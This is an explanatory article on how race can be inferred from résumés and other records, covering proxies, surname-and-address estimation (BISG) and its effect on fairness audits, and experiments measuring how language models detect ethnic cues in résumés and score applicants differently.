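# Inferring race from résumés and applicant data, and separating race from socioeconomic status

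## What it means to infer race from an application

Inferring race from an application means estimating an applicant's race from the other information in the application. People who read résumés have always been able to do this. The question is now also technical because employers use software to score applications before a person reads them, and recently that software has included large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from basing hiring decisions on race. Leaving race out of a model's inputs doesn't guarantee compliance, because the model may still infer it from the rest of the application.

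An invented application for an accounts clerk job in Miami has no race field. The applicant, Marcus Jean-Baptiste, lives in Little Haiti, a neighbourhood with a large Haitian-American population. He has a degree from Florida A&M, a historically Black university, speaks English and Haitian Creole, and belongs to Alpha Phi Alpha, a historically Black fraternity. His last employer was a community clinic a few streets from his home. None of these entries states his race, but each is more common among Black Americans than among other Americans. A reader who considered them together would guess that he is Black and would very probably be right. Each entry also contains other information. For example, the degree is a qualification, Creole is useful at a front desk in Miami, and the address is associated with a certain level of rent.

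Researchers call entries like these proxies, meaning features that are statistically associated with race and can stand in for it, whether or not anyone intends this. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that a proxy can be a single entry or a combination of many. For example, a name on a résumé can reveal a person's gender, and so can a browsing history in which no single visit reveals much. Recoverability is how accurately the features that remain in an application predict race. Ceccon and colleagues measure this kind of predictability by training a classifier (a program that learns to sort cases into groups) on all the other features at once and reporting its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives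 1.

Socioeconomic status, or SES, is a person's or family's position in income, education and occupation. Applications seldom state SES or race, but an unpaid internship in an expensive city suggests that the applicant's parents could pay the rent.

A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, creating a non-causal association between them. Suppose applicants with a certain first name get fewer interviews. Their parents' education may have influenced both the choice of name and, through schooling, the strength of the résumé. The name would then be associated with rejection without causing it.

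A mediator is a factor through which a cause has its effect. If earlier employers turned an applicant away because of race, the applicant now has fewer years of experience, and a model that gives higher scores for more experience will score the applicant lower. Comparing only applicants with equal experience hides this part of the effect of race.

A résumé entry can be both a mediator and a proxy. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built *PopResume*, a set of 60,800 synthetic résumés based on US population statistics. Their diagram shows one route from race to a résumé's score through education and work experience, and another through name and address. All four are mediators in the formal sense, and the address is also a proxy. Researchers disagree about where socioeconomic status belongs in such a diagram.

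### Whose answer counts as the applicant's race

The measured accuracy of race predictions depends on which measure of race they are checked against. Some studies use self-reported race, and others use race recorded by an official. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, took their labels from police reports and caution that these may not match how the arrested people identify. A third measure is perceived race, the race a reader believes an applicant to be. Perceived race matters most directly for discrimination by a reader, since an employer who turns away applicants thought to be Black will also turn away some who are not.

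Walia and colleagues also draw on the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of signals such as name, language, location and appearance rather than a single attribute. On that view, an experiment that changes only the name on a résumé changes one of these signals and leaves the others the same.

Yu and colleagues note that public résumé collections usually lack race labels for privacy reasons, so in many experiments the researchers assign race themselves. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies chosen to suggest one of four ethnic groups. Language models then named the intended group with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997. (F1 combines the share of a group's members that the model finds with how often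 it is right when it names that group; 1 is perfect.) Because the researchers chose these markers from common stereotypes, the scores show that models associate the markers with ethnic groups much as people do. They are a poor guide to how often a model would be right about actual Singaporeans, many of whom have hobbies that don't fit the stereotypes.

### Recovery, representation and use

People often confuse three questions: whether someone can recover race from the data, whether the model represents race internally, and whether race changes the decision. Race may be recoverable from the data even if the model doesn't represent it, and a model may represent race without that affecting its decision.

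Whether race can be recovered from an application depends on what the application contains, whether or not the hiring model uses that information. Anyone holding the full Jean-Baptiste application could work out the applicant's race, but a screening program whose only input is the score on a bookkeeping test may have almost no information about it.

Representation concerns what the model computes internally. A neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, and its final layer weights those numbers to produce an output. To test whether the list contains information about race, researchers freeze the network, remove the final layer and train a new one to predict race from the list. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined this test on chest X-rays, using patients' self-reported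 race. With a network trained to detect disease, the new layer identified White, Asian and Black patients with AUCs of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.78.

That result alone doesn't show that the network learned race. Glocker and colleagues repeated the test with a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, and got 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78. Even a network with random weights, which had no training at all, gave between 0.67 and 0.75. The X-rays contain information about race, and almost any transformation of them preserves some that a newly trained layer can use. The disease network had lost part of this information, since a network trained directly to predict race scored about 0.17 higher on average.

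A positive result on this test is weak evidence that a model uses race. Glocker and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, because the model's original final layer may give the relevant numbers no weight. In further checks, they found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, though they warn that they could have missed weak links. The models did detect one condition, fluid around the lungs, less well in Black patients.

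Use is about the decision itself. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, set two conditions for what they call proxy use. Some intermediate result in the model's calculation must be strongly associated with the protected group, and changing that result while holding everything else fixed must be able to change the output. They illustrate this with a bank that decides on loans by ZIP code, where two codes are mostly white and two mostly Black:

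- If the bank lends only in the two white codes, it uses race by proxy.
- If it lends in one white code and one Black code, say because both are suburbs, it relies on ZIP code just as heavily. It could have inferred race from the code, but its rule has nothing to do with race.
- If it favours the white codes and then adds offers to people with little interest in a loan, it can arrange for offers not to differ by race overall. It has used race and left no gap for an auditor to find.

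Language models in hiring experiments also vary in how much racial and ethnic cues affect their decisions. In head-to-head comparisons of Singaporean résumés, some of the models that Tan and colleagues tested showed fairly little preference between résumés with and without ethnic markers, while others showed considerably more. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, covering two genders and six groups, with identical work history, education and skills. When told to consider the entire profile, the models gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and evaluator role. Differences by race were less consistent across models, although every model received the same cues.

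### Why deleting the race field is not enough

The simplest safeguard is to remove race from the model's inputs, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of an employer who removes ethnicity from résumés, where geographic location may still encode it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes discrimination based on redundant encoding, in which a decision-maker can replace an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice, even if nobody recognises that it is. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines redundant encodings as ways of predicting protected attributes from other features.

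In *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan point out that many features, each only slightly correlated with group membership, can together predict it accurately. If a model relied on the race field and someone deletes it, retraining will tend to produce the same function from the remaining features. This happens without anyone intending it, because it improves the model's accuracy at predicting past decisions. They add that a small, hand-picked set of features may not predict group membership well, so the problem is worst with detailed inputs such as a full résumé.

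A small example puts numbers on this. An employer has hired 30% of applicants from group A and 15% of applicants from group B. The groups are the same size. Of group A, 80% live in the north of the city, and of group B, 80% live in the south. Within each group the hiring rate is the same in both areas. Now train a model on these past decisions with area as its only input. Northern applicants are four-fifths A and one-fifth B, so the model's prediction for them is

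0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 15% = 27%.

For southern applicants the proportions reverse:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 15% = 18%.

The model gives everyone in an area the same prediction, but the two groups mostly live in different areas. The average prediction for group A is 0.8 × 27% + 0.2 × 18% = 25.2%, and for group B it is 0.2 × 27% + 0.8 × 18% = 19.8%. Even though area is a weak proxy for group, the predictions reproduce 5.4 percentage points of the original 15-point gap between the groups.

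Suppose a second feature, perhaps the type of college, also divides the groups 80 to 20 and is unrelated to area within each group. Adding it raises the gap in average predictions to 7.9 points. With three such features the gap is 9.9, and with five it is 12.1. Real features overlap (people who live near each other often attend the same colleges), so each new one usually adds less than this, but the gap still grows.

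The example also shows that deleting the race field can narrow the gap, since the model would have reproduced all 15 points with the field and the gap is 5.4 without it. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, find more generally that leaving out a protected attribute can reduce disparities with almost no loss of accuracy, across several datasets and types of model. In one of their cases, a model assigned unemployed people to job training, and a version without the protected attribute would have performed equally well and treated the groups more evenly.

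Their analysis also shows that a small gap in average predictions can become a large gap in decisions, because decisions depend on how many people in each group fall on each side of a cutoff. Suppose the employer interviews the better-scoring half of the applicants. That half is everyone in the north, which includes 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The 5.4-point gap in average predictions becomes a 60-point gap in interview rates.

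Blinding has the same problem in practice. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from police reports with race, names and skin colour redacted. Walia and colleagues found that race was still partly predictable from reports redacted to that standard. Also removing locations and a wider range of physical descriptions eliminated 43.1% of the remaining signal.

### What the gap leaves open

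The area model may have picked up race, but the same postcode also predicts income and schooling. A second employer might ignore group and hire 27% of northern applicants and 18% of southern ones because northern schools teach more bookkeeping. A model trained on that employer's decisions, again with area as its only input, would be identical to the first, including the 5.4-point gap, even though it would reflect a preference for bookkeeping rather than for group A. The term "redlining" also covers both race and poverty. Dwork and colleagues cite a definition of it as denying services to a neighbourhood, generally "because its residents are people of color or are poor".

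In this example, someone could tell the two employers apart by comparing A and B within each area in the hiring records. Hardt and colleagues prove that records are not always enough to distinguish such cases. They construct two imaginary worlds. In one, the score is the sum of a surrogate for race, such as the languages spoken at home, and a feature that reflects the outcome being predicted, such as a financial record. In the other, the score is wealth, which differs by race and directly determines how likely a person is to repay a loan. The first score looks like racial profiling and the second like ordinary credit assessment. Yet the researchers choose the numbers so that every combination of race, outcome and score is as frequent in one world as in the other. No test that uses only those three quantities can distinguish the worlds. Adding the underlying features to the data does not help,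 because wealth can equal the sum of the other two features for every person. Distinguishing the worlds requires outside knowledge of what the variables mean and which of them cause which.

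## Estimating race from names and addresses

An applicant's surname and home address are often enough for a good guess at the applicant's race, at least in the United States. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines published census tables to estimate a probability for each racial group. Researchers and regulators mostly use it to look for racial gaps in records that don't include race. Its errors show how accurately a name and address predict race, and they also distort the gaps that auditors measure.

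### How the formula works

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula in terms of two numbers for each racial group r. The first, P(r | s), is the share of people with surname s who belong to the group. It comes from a Census Bureau table of surnames. The second, P(g | r), is the share of the group's whole national population that lives in area g. BISG multiplies the two:

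P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each group's product by the sum of all groups' products gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose equal numbers of Black and White Americans have a certain surname, and nobody else has it. An applicant with this surname lives in an area that is home to 4 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate in the area gives 0.5 × 4 = 2 for Black and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for White, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 2 / 2.5 = 80%. If the two rates were reversed, the probability would be 20%.

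*Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (Li, 2023) uses population figures in which White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about 4.7 to 1. At that ratio, Black people make up only about 46% of the first area's Black and White residents. If equal numbers of Black and White people have the surname, a given Black American is 4.7 times as likely to have it as a given White American, so the surname raises the probability that a resident is Black to 80%.

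An extension called BIFSG also uses the first name f. It multiplies by a third number, P(f | r), the share of the group with that first name. If the applicant's first name is three times as common among Black Americans as among White Americans, the 80% becomes 92% and the 20% becomes 43%. First names should help most in telling Black from White applicants because, as Li notes, the two groups often have similar surnames, while many Black Americans have distinctive first names.

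### From health research to car loans

BISG came out of research on racial disparities in health care, where insurers and hospitals often had no record of their patients' race. Researchers had guessed race from either surnames or addresses alone, and BISG combined the two.

US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but it also generally bars them from asking applicants about race, except for mortgages. A regulator that wants to check a car lender's prices for discrimination therefore has to estimate the borrowers' race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did this with BISG, and its analysis supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank in 2013 over the prices that minority borrowers paid for car loans. Related cases against other car lenders followed.

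Critics questioned whether estimated race could justify penalties of that size. In 2015 the Republican staff of the House Committee on Financial Services published a report with "junk science" in its title. Baines and Courchane (2014) raised a statistical objection in a study for a lenders' trade association. They used mortgage data, because mortgage lenders do record race, and found that estimated race tended to overstate the gaps compared with recorded race. Later work, which Xin and colleagues review, found errors in both directions.

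The method has since spread to insurance. In 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a rule that would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG every year and test whether their decisions and prices differed by estimated race.

### What the formula assumes

Multiplying the numbers is correct only if surname and address are independent within each racial group. Among Black Americans, for example, a person's surname must not help predict where they live. BIFSG requires the same independence for first names.

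This is never exactly true. Relatives share surnames and often live near each other. The census categories are also broad. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to have a high income. Similarly, Black Americans with Haitian surnames are much more likely than other Black Americans to live in Miami, so BISG would give too little weight to the match between the name and address of Marcus Jean-Baptiste, the invented applicant from Little Haiti. Names also vary with social class within a racial group, and class affects where people can afford to live.

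The violation seems to be small at the county level. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) converted the surnames of voters in Florida and North Carolina into lists of numbers, with similar names getting similar numbers. Within a racial group, differences between counties explained at most 0.61% of the variation in these numbers beyond what chance would produce. But counties are large, so this test could easily miss cousins who live on the same street.

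BISG also assumes that the census tables describe the people under study. The surname table includes only names that occur at least 100 times. The 2010 version listed 162,254 surnames, covering about 90% of the population. Almost 3.9 million other surnames appeared only once. Li notes that the missing names are often African or Eastern European, so the gaps affect some groups more than others. For an applicant with an unlisted name, BISG can use only the address.

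Tables of first names have covered fewer names. The usual list for BIFSG came from 2.7 million mortgage applications and had 91,526 first names. When Li tested BIFSG with that list on small-business borrowers, the method produced estimates for far fewer Black borrowers than BISG did, and those estimates were slightly worse. Li then built a list of almost 1.2 million first names from voter records, which fixed much of the problem.

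Chasalow and colleagues estimated race without name tables. They asked a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to list surnames typical of each racial group, then used the lists to sort all surnames into clusters of similar names. They inferred which groups use each cluster from census counts. For example, a cluster that is more common where more Asian people live is probably common among Asian people. The results were nearly as good as BISG's for White voters in both states and for Hispanic voters in Florida, but worse for Black and Asian voters.

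The census step matters because the model's lists alone predicted race poorly. Only 25% of the Florida voters whose surname was on the list of Black surnames were Black, and only 17% of those with a surname on the Asian list were Asian. The Asian list included Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The lists contained names that people associate with a group, but didn't reflect how many people outside the group have the same names.

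### How often the estimates are right

North Carolina asks people for their race when they register to vote, so researchers can check estimates against the voters' own answers. Xin and colleagues applied BIFSG to 1,851,858 voters in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters, and labelled each person with the most probable group. The label matched the voter's own answer for 81% of them, but labelling everyone White would have been right for 67%.

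Overall accuracy also hides differences between groups. For each group, precision is the share of people given the group's label who belong to it, and recall is the share of the group's members who receive the label. The "accuracy" column in the published results gives precision, and recall can be calculated from the same counts.

| Group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| White | 86.1% | 91.0% |
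| Black | 73.9% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| Asian | 66.7% | 56.9% |
| Others | 20.0% | 13.4% |

About three-quarters of the people BIFSG labelled Black were Black, but it labelled only about 65% of Black voters correctly and most of the rest White. It labelled 140,072 Black voters White and only 82,036 White voters Black, so the number of people labelled Black was 12% lower than the number of Black voters. Xin and colleagues nevertheless describe the errors between Black and White voters as fairly balanced.

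Keeping the probabilities avoids much of this undercount. Chasalow and colleagues used BISG to estimate the racial make-up of Florida's electorate. Giving each voter the most probable label overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

### How mislabelling shrinks a gap

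An auditor usually wants to know how an outcome differs between groups. Xin and colleagues studied this by matching each North Carolina voter to an average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. The premiums came from a price-comparison website and assumed a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The matched premiums were on average $2.655 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters.

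With estimated race, the auditor compares people labelled Black with people labelled White, and each of these sets is a mixture of true groups. If mislabelled people pay, on average, the same as the rest of their true group, the average for a label is

average for label j = Σ (share of label j who belong to group k) × (true average of group k),

where the sum runs over all the true groups k.

The published counts are enough to work this out. Measured from the White average, the true averages are $2.655 for Black voters, $3.546 for Hispanic voters, $2.041 for Asian voters and $2.533 for others. Of the people labelled Black, 73.87% are Black, 1.05% Hispanic, 0.48% Asian and 2.99% others, and the remaining 21.61% are White and add nothing. The average for the label is

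0.7387 × 2.655 + 0.0105 × 3.546 + 0.0048 × 2.041 + 0.0299 × 2.533 = 2.084.

People labelled White are also a mixture, since 10.71% of them are Black, 0.95% Hispanic, 0.50% Asian and 1.73% others. Their average is

0.1071 × 2.655 + 0.0095 × 3.546 + 0.0050 × 2.041 + 0.0173 × 2.533 = 0.372.

The gap between the labelled groups is 2.084 − 0.372 = 1.712. Xin and colleagues got the same figure by replacing each voter's premium with the average for the voter's self-reported group and comparing the labelled groups. Mislabelling alone makes the estimated gap more than a third smaller than the true gap, even though 81% of the labels are right.

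With only two groups, the measured gap is the true gap times 1 − a − b, where a is the share of people labelled Black who are White, and b is the share of people labelled White who are Black. Chasalow and colleagues prove that this holds within any single area, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on the name except through race. In that setting, labelling always shrinks the gap unless the labels are perfect or there is no gap.

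### When errors follow neighbourhoods

Xin and colleagues compared the actual premiums of people labelled Black and people labelled White and found a gap of $3.421, not $1.712. This was larger than the true gap of $2.655.

The mixture formula fails here because mislabelled people are not typical of their group. BIFSG uses the address, so it tends to label White people Black if they live in mostly Black areas, and Black people White if they live in mostly White areas. If one ZIP code has 1,000 more Black voters than another of the same size, the researchers estimate that BIFSG would label about 1,224 more people Black there. Premiums depend mostly on where people live, and they are higher where more Black people live. A White voter whom BIFSG labels Black because of the neighbourhood therefore also tends to pay that neighbourhood's higher premium.

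Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, illustrate the same problem using a lender and two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only the addresses labels all the richer residents A and all the poorer ones B, and so finds a gap of 100 points.

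The auditor could instead weight people by their probabilities, counting each resident of the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B. Weighting gives exactly 40 points in this case, but it gives the wrong answer when the lender treats A and B differently within a neighbourhood. The first two lending rules in the table are from Chen and colleagues, and the third reverses the second. All gaps are in percentage points in favour of group A.

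| Approval rates | True gap | Gap from labels | Gap from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area 100%, poorer area 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Richer area: A 70%, B 80%. Poorer area: A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Richer area: A 80%, B 70%. Poorer area: A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

Auditors most want to catch the third rule, under which group B does worse than its neighbours from group A. Weighting understates the gap this rule produces because it gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same probabilities of belonging to A and B, which hides any difference between neighbours from the two groups.

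Chen and colleagues found both kinds of error in about 17 million real mortgage applications, using the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract (a small neighbourhood unit) to estimate race. Labels overstated the gap in approvals between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weights understated it. Raising the cutoff for labelling an applicant from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants without a label. These results support the critics of the Ally case in that estimated race can exaggerate a gap. They don't show that the Ally estimate was too high, since that depends on how the bureau used the probabilities and how Ally's prices varied within and between neighbourhoods.

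Controlling for socioeconomic status may not correct the error from using estimated race. Xin and colleagues compared people of the same age group and gender and adjusted for the median family income, poverty rate and unemployment rate of their ZIP code. The Black–White gap fell to $1.736 with self-reported race and $2.272 with estimated race, so estimated race still overstated the gap by 31%. The two measures gave much closer results for Asian and Hispanic voters ($1.180 and $1.183 for Asian voters, for example), so the size of the error for one group is a poor guide to its size for the others.

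The researchers assigned each voter's premium using only ZIP code, age and gender, so the remaining $1.736 cannot come from insurers charging Black drivers more because of their race. The gap remains because three averages don't capture everything that makes one ZIP code more expensive than another, such as traffic or theft, and some of what they miss is associated with race. Insurers might still be setting prices by area in a way that burdens Black drivers without good reason, but the regression cannot show whether they are. The same caution applies to a hiring audit that finds a gap after controlling for the average income of applicants' neighbourhoods.

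### Correcting the gap

Better race estimates would reduce these errors, but researchers have also looked for ways to measure racial gaps correctly using imperfect estimates. Each method depends on an assumption about how names, race and outcomes are related.

Labelling each applicant with one race can give a different interview gap from weighting by probabilities, as an invented example shows. An employer receives 200 applications from one area, 100 from people named Hale and 100 from people named Booker. BISG estimates that 20% of the Hales and 80% of the Bookers are Black and the rest are White, and these estimates are correct. The employer interviews 26 Hales and 14 Bookers. Labelling all Hales White and all Bookers Black gives interview rates of 26% for White applicants and 14% for Black applicants, a gap of 12 points. Weighting by the probabilities gives rates of 23.6% and 16.4%, a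 gap of 7.2 points.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, make no assumption about how race affects the outcome. They ask which gaps are possible given the data. The auditor knows that 80 Bookers are Black and that 14 had interviews, but not how many of the 14 are Black. In general, if a fraction p of the people with a given name and address are Black and a fraction q get an interview, the fraction who are both lies between

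max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

Between 0 and 14 of the Bookers interviewed are Black. For the Hales, the range is 0 to 20, because only 20 Hales are Black. Black applicants may therefore have received from 0 to 34 of the 40 interviews. With 100 applicants of each race, the gap in interview rates is between 40 percentage points in favour of White applicants and 28 points in favour of Black applicants.

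These bounds still require the race probabilities to be correct for the people under study. They are narrow if name and address predict either race or the outcome almost perfectly. If 5% of the Hales and 95% of the Bookers were Black, the same interview numbers would put the gap between 2 and 22 points in favour of White applicants, and the auditor could be sure of its direction. Real data are seldom that informative. Kallus and colleagues computed bounds for a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income to estimate race because the public records omit names. The bounds contained the true gaps, but they were wide and also contained zero. Using income as well as county barely narrowed them.

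McCartan and colleagues get a single number by making a stronger assumption: among people of the same race in the same area, the surname has no connection with the outcome. They call their method BIRDiE. It uses the surname as an instrument, a variable that is associated with the supposed cause (race) and with the outcome only through that cause. If B and W are the interview rates for Black and White applicants, the two surnames then give two equations:

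Bookers: 0.8 B + 0.2 W = 14%

Hales: 0.2 B + 0.8 W = 26%

The solution is B = 10% and W = 30%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Real data have thousands of surnames and many areas, so BIRDiE applies the same idea by fitting a statistical model instead of solving equations exactly.

McCartan and colleagues tested it on a million North Carolina voters, using Democratic registration as the outcome. The true gap between Black and White voters was 54.6 points. Weighting gave 24.1, labelling gave 32.5, and their preferred version of BIRDiE gave 48.5. Labelling understated this gap, although it had overstated the gap in premiums. This is probably because party registration differs strongly by race even among neighbours, while the premiums don't differ among neighbours of the same age and gender.

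BIRDiE would be wrong if the employer in the example reacted to the surname itself. Suppose the employer dislikes the name Booker and interviews 14% of Bookers and 26% of Hales, whatever their race. The data would be the same as before, but the true gap between Black and White applicants would be 7.2 points. Weighting would estimate that gap correctly, and BIRDiE's estimate of 20 points would be far too high. The auditor can't tell from the interview records which of the two cases is real.

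Weighting needs the opposite assumption, that race makes no difference among people with the same surname and address. McCartan and colleagues discuss both assumptions for a manager who reads applications on paper. If the manager sees no names, the surname is a reasonable instrument. If the manager sees them, weighting works as long as the race estimate uses all the information the manager used. The same is true of a language model that scores résumés. Apart from randomness, its score depends only on the text it receives, so an auditor could weight correctly with accurate race probabilities based on the whole text. BISG doesn't provide these because it uses only the surname and address, and ignores the college, the languages and everything else on the résumé.

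The surname can also fail as an instrument even when employers never see it, because Asian Americans named Gupta, for example, may differ from other Asian applicants in education. McCartan and colleagues suggest grouping surnames by likely national origin and comparing people within those groups, which helps if origin is the main problem. For credit approval, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests estimating race from the surname alone when location breaks the required assumption. This gives noisier results but still leads to the right answer with enough data.

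### From voters to job applicants

Most tests of BISG use voters because some states record their race. Li instead tested it on 200,000 small-business owners who took government loans during the pandemic, sampled to match the country's racial make-up. Among borrowers with a surname in the tables, 68.9% of those BISG labelled Black were Black, and it correctly identified 67.5% of Black borrowers. These figures are close to those for North Carolina voters, which suggests that BISG typically identifies about two-thirds of Black adults.

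Precision is less likely to carry over, because it depends on the racial mix of the applicants. In North Carolina, 23% of the voters were Black, and BIFSG wrongly labelled 7% of the other voters Black. If 5% of an employer's applicants were Black and these error rates stayed the same, just a third of the people labelled Black would be Black. McCartan and colleagues recommend replacing the national racial mix in the formula with the mix of the people under study, if it is known, but an employer that never collected race may not know it.

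Many résumés give only a city, but this may lower accuracy by only a few percentage points. In McCartan and colleagues' voter data, BISG labelled 79.6% of people correctly using the census block, which is often a single city block, and 76.2% using only the county. Labelling everyone White would have been correct for about 71%.

Job applicants also differ from voters, and nobody seems to have measured how the differences affect BISG. Applicants include recent immigrants who are not yet citizens and so cannot vote, and their surnames are more likely to be missing from the tables. Applicants for a particular job are also not a random sample of their neighbourhoods. A Black accountant may live in a mostly White suburb, where BISG is more likely to label the accountant White. If that happens often, recall for Black people would be lower among applicants for professional jobs than in the adult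 population.

Estimated race exaggerated the gap in the insurance data because premiums followed ZIP codes. Interview decisions depend on much more than the address, so the same distortion should not be assumed in hiring, where estimated race could exaggerate or understate the gap.

BISG's errors about applicants may also resemble those of the person or program reading the applications. Li gives "Dorothy Brown" as an example of a name that provides almost no indication of whether its owner is Black or White. If a Black applicant named Dorothy Brown lives in a mostly White area, BISG will probably label her White, and a reader who rejects applicants with names that seem Black will probably not reject her. The Black applicants whom BISG correctly identifies will therefore be more likely than Black applicants overall to have names that such a reader would reject. An audit based on BISG labels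 could then find a larger gap than one based on self-reported race, and the larger figure would be closer to the penalty for seeming Black on paper.

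## Recovering race after the name is removed

Some employers delete names, photographs and contact details before anyone reads an application. BISG can't produce an estimate without a surname or an address, but the rest of the application may still suggest the applicant's race. Marcus Jean-Baptiste's application would still list the historically Black university, the fraternity, the Haitian Creole and the clinic in Little Haiti.

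Researchers have mostly studied this by adding such details to invented résumés and asking language models to guess the applicant's background. Models recognise strong cues almost perfectly. There is much less evidence about how many real applicants provide such cues.

### The Singapore experiment

Tan and colleagues designed their experiment to imitate résumés that an employer has already anonymised. A language model wrote 100 neutral résumés, each for a different job advertisement. The advertisements covered 20 occupations, and none required a particular language or ethnicity. The researchers then added a section of markers for eight kinds of applicant (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women). Each kind had five versions, which made 40 variants of every résumé and 4,000 in total. One Malay man, for example, speaks English and Malay, practises the martial art silat, helps with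 crowd control at Friday prayers and works out at a gym. Work history, education and skills were the same in all 40 variants of a résumé.

The models' F1 scores for ethnicity, all above 0.92, came from a prompt that made the task easy. Its instructions were to guess "based on stereotypes" and to answer "Unsure" only if a résumé had no markers. A worked example in the prompt classified a rugby player who knew Italian and Spanish as a Caucasian man.

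To find out which markers mattered, the researchers removed hobbies, volunteering, activities and languages, in that order. They measured macro-F1, the average of the groups' F1 scores. Gemini 3 Flash's macro-F1 for ethnicity was 0.972 with all four markers and stayed at about 0.97 to 0.99 as the first three were removed. It fell to 0.130 when languages were removed too. A model that gave the same answer for every résumé would score 0.10, so almost no information about ethnicity remained.

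The language line was therefore enough to identify the group. The other markers may also contain information about ethnicity. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because the language line was still there each time the researchers removed one of them. A reader who saw only the Friday prayers would probably also guess that the applicant was Malay. Inferring gender depended on the other markers. Macro-F1 for gender was 0.474 with languages alone, 0.774 with activities added, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies.

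People could also infer ethnicity from the markers. Thirty-two working professionals in Singapore, 29 of them Chinese, each judged five résumés as the researchers revealed the markers one at a time. Before seeing any markers, they answered "cannot determine" for ethnicity 87.5% of the time. With all four markers visible, they named the intended group in 154 of 160 judgements and answered "cannot determine" in the other six.

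### Decisions in the Singapore experiment

The markers also affected which résumés the 18 models chose. In one test, a model compared each variant with the neutral résumé it came from, which had no section on languages and interests, and could choose either one or declare a tie. A tie counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50% would indicate no preference between the two. For occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women, win rates averaged 64.8% for Chinese variants, 60.8% for Caucasian, 59.3% for Malay and 58.0% for Indian. Across all jobs, the gap between a model's most and least favoured of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points.

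In another test, the models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group had a résumé with the top score for its job. The average gap between the best and worst groups was 6.3 points. Chinese men had the best average rank in both tests, and Malay and Indian applicants tended to rank lowest. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the gaps.

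Some markers could reflect skill as well as ethnicity. For example, the Chinese male markers included a robotics club, which might reasonably impress an employer. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with résumés that differed from the neutral version only in the language line. The Chinese variant had the highest win rate in all four models they tested, and the gap between groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. Robotics clubs can't explain this result, but Mandarin may be useful at work in a mostly Chinese city even when the advertisement doesn't ask for it.

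The researchers describe their results as a measure of how vulnerable models are to obvious cues, not as an estimate of discrimination in real hiring. They warn that the results may not extend to subtler markers or other countries. The recovery scores depend on the same obvious cues, so they are probably close to an upper limit for ordinary résumés.

### Without the language line

An employer can easily delete a list of languages. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether that would be enough to hide an applicant's race. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. They then added descriptions of community involvement, activities and interests to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. These cues came in three strengths, called explicit, community and subtle.

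Nine language models with publicly available weights guessed the background and were allowed to answer that they could not determine it. With explicit cues, every model was right every time. With subtle cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% for the weakest model to 69.0% for the strongest. Random guessing among the five groups would give 20%. Average accuracy over all three cue strengths was 75.7%, which implies about 64% for the two weaker strengths together.

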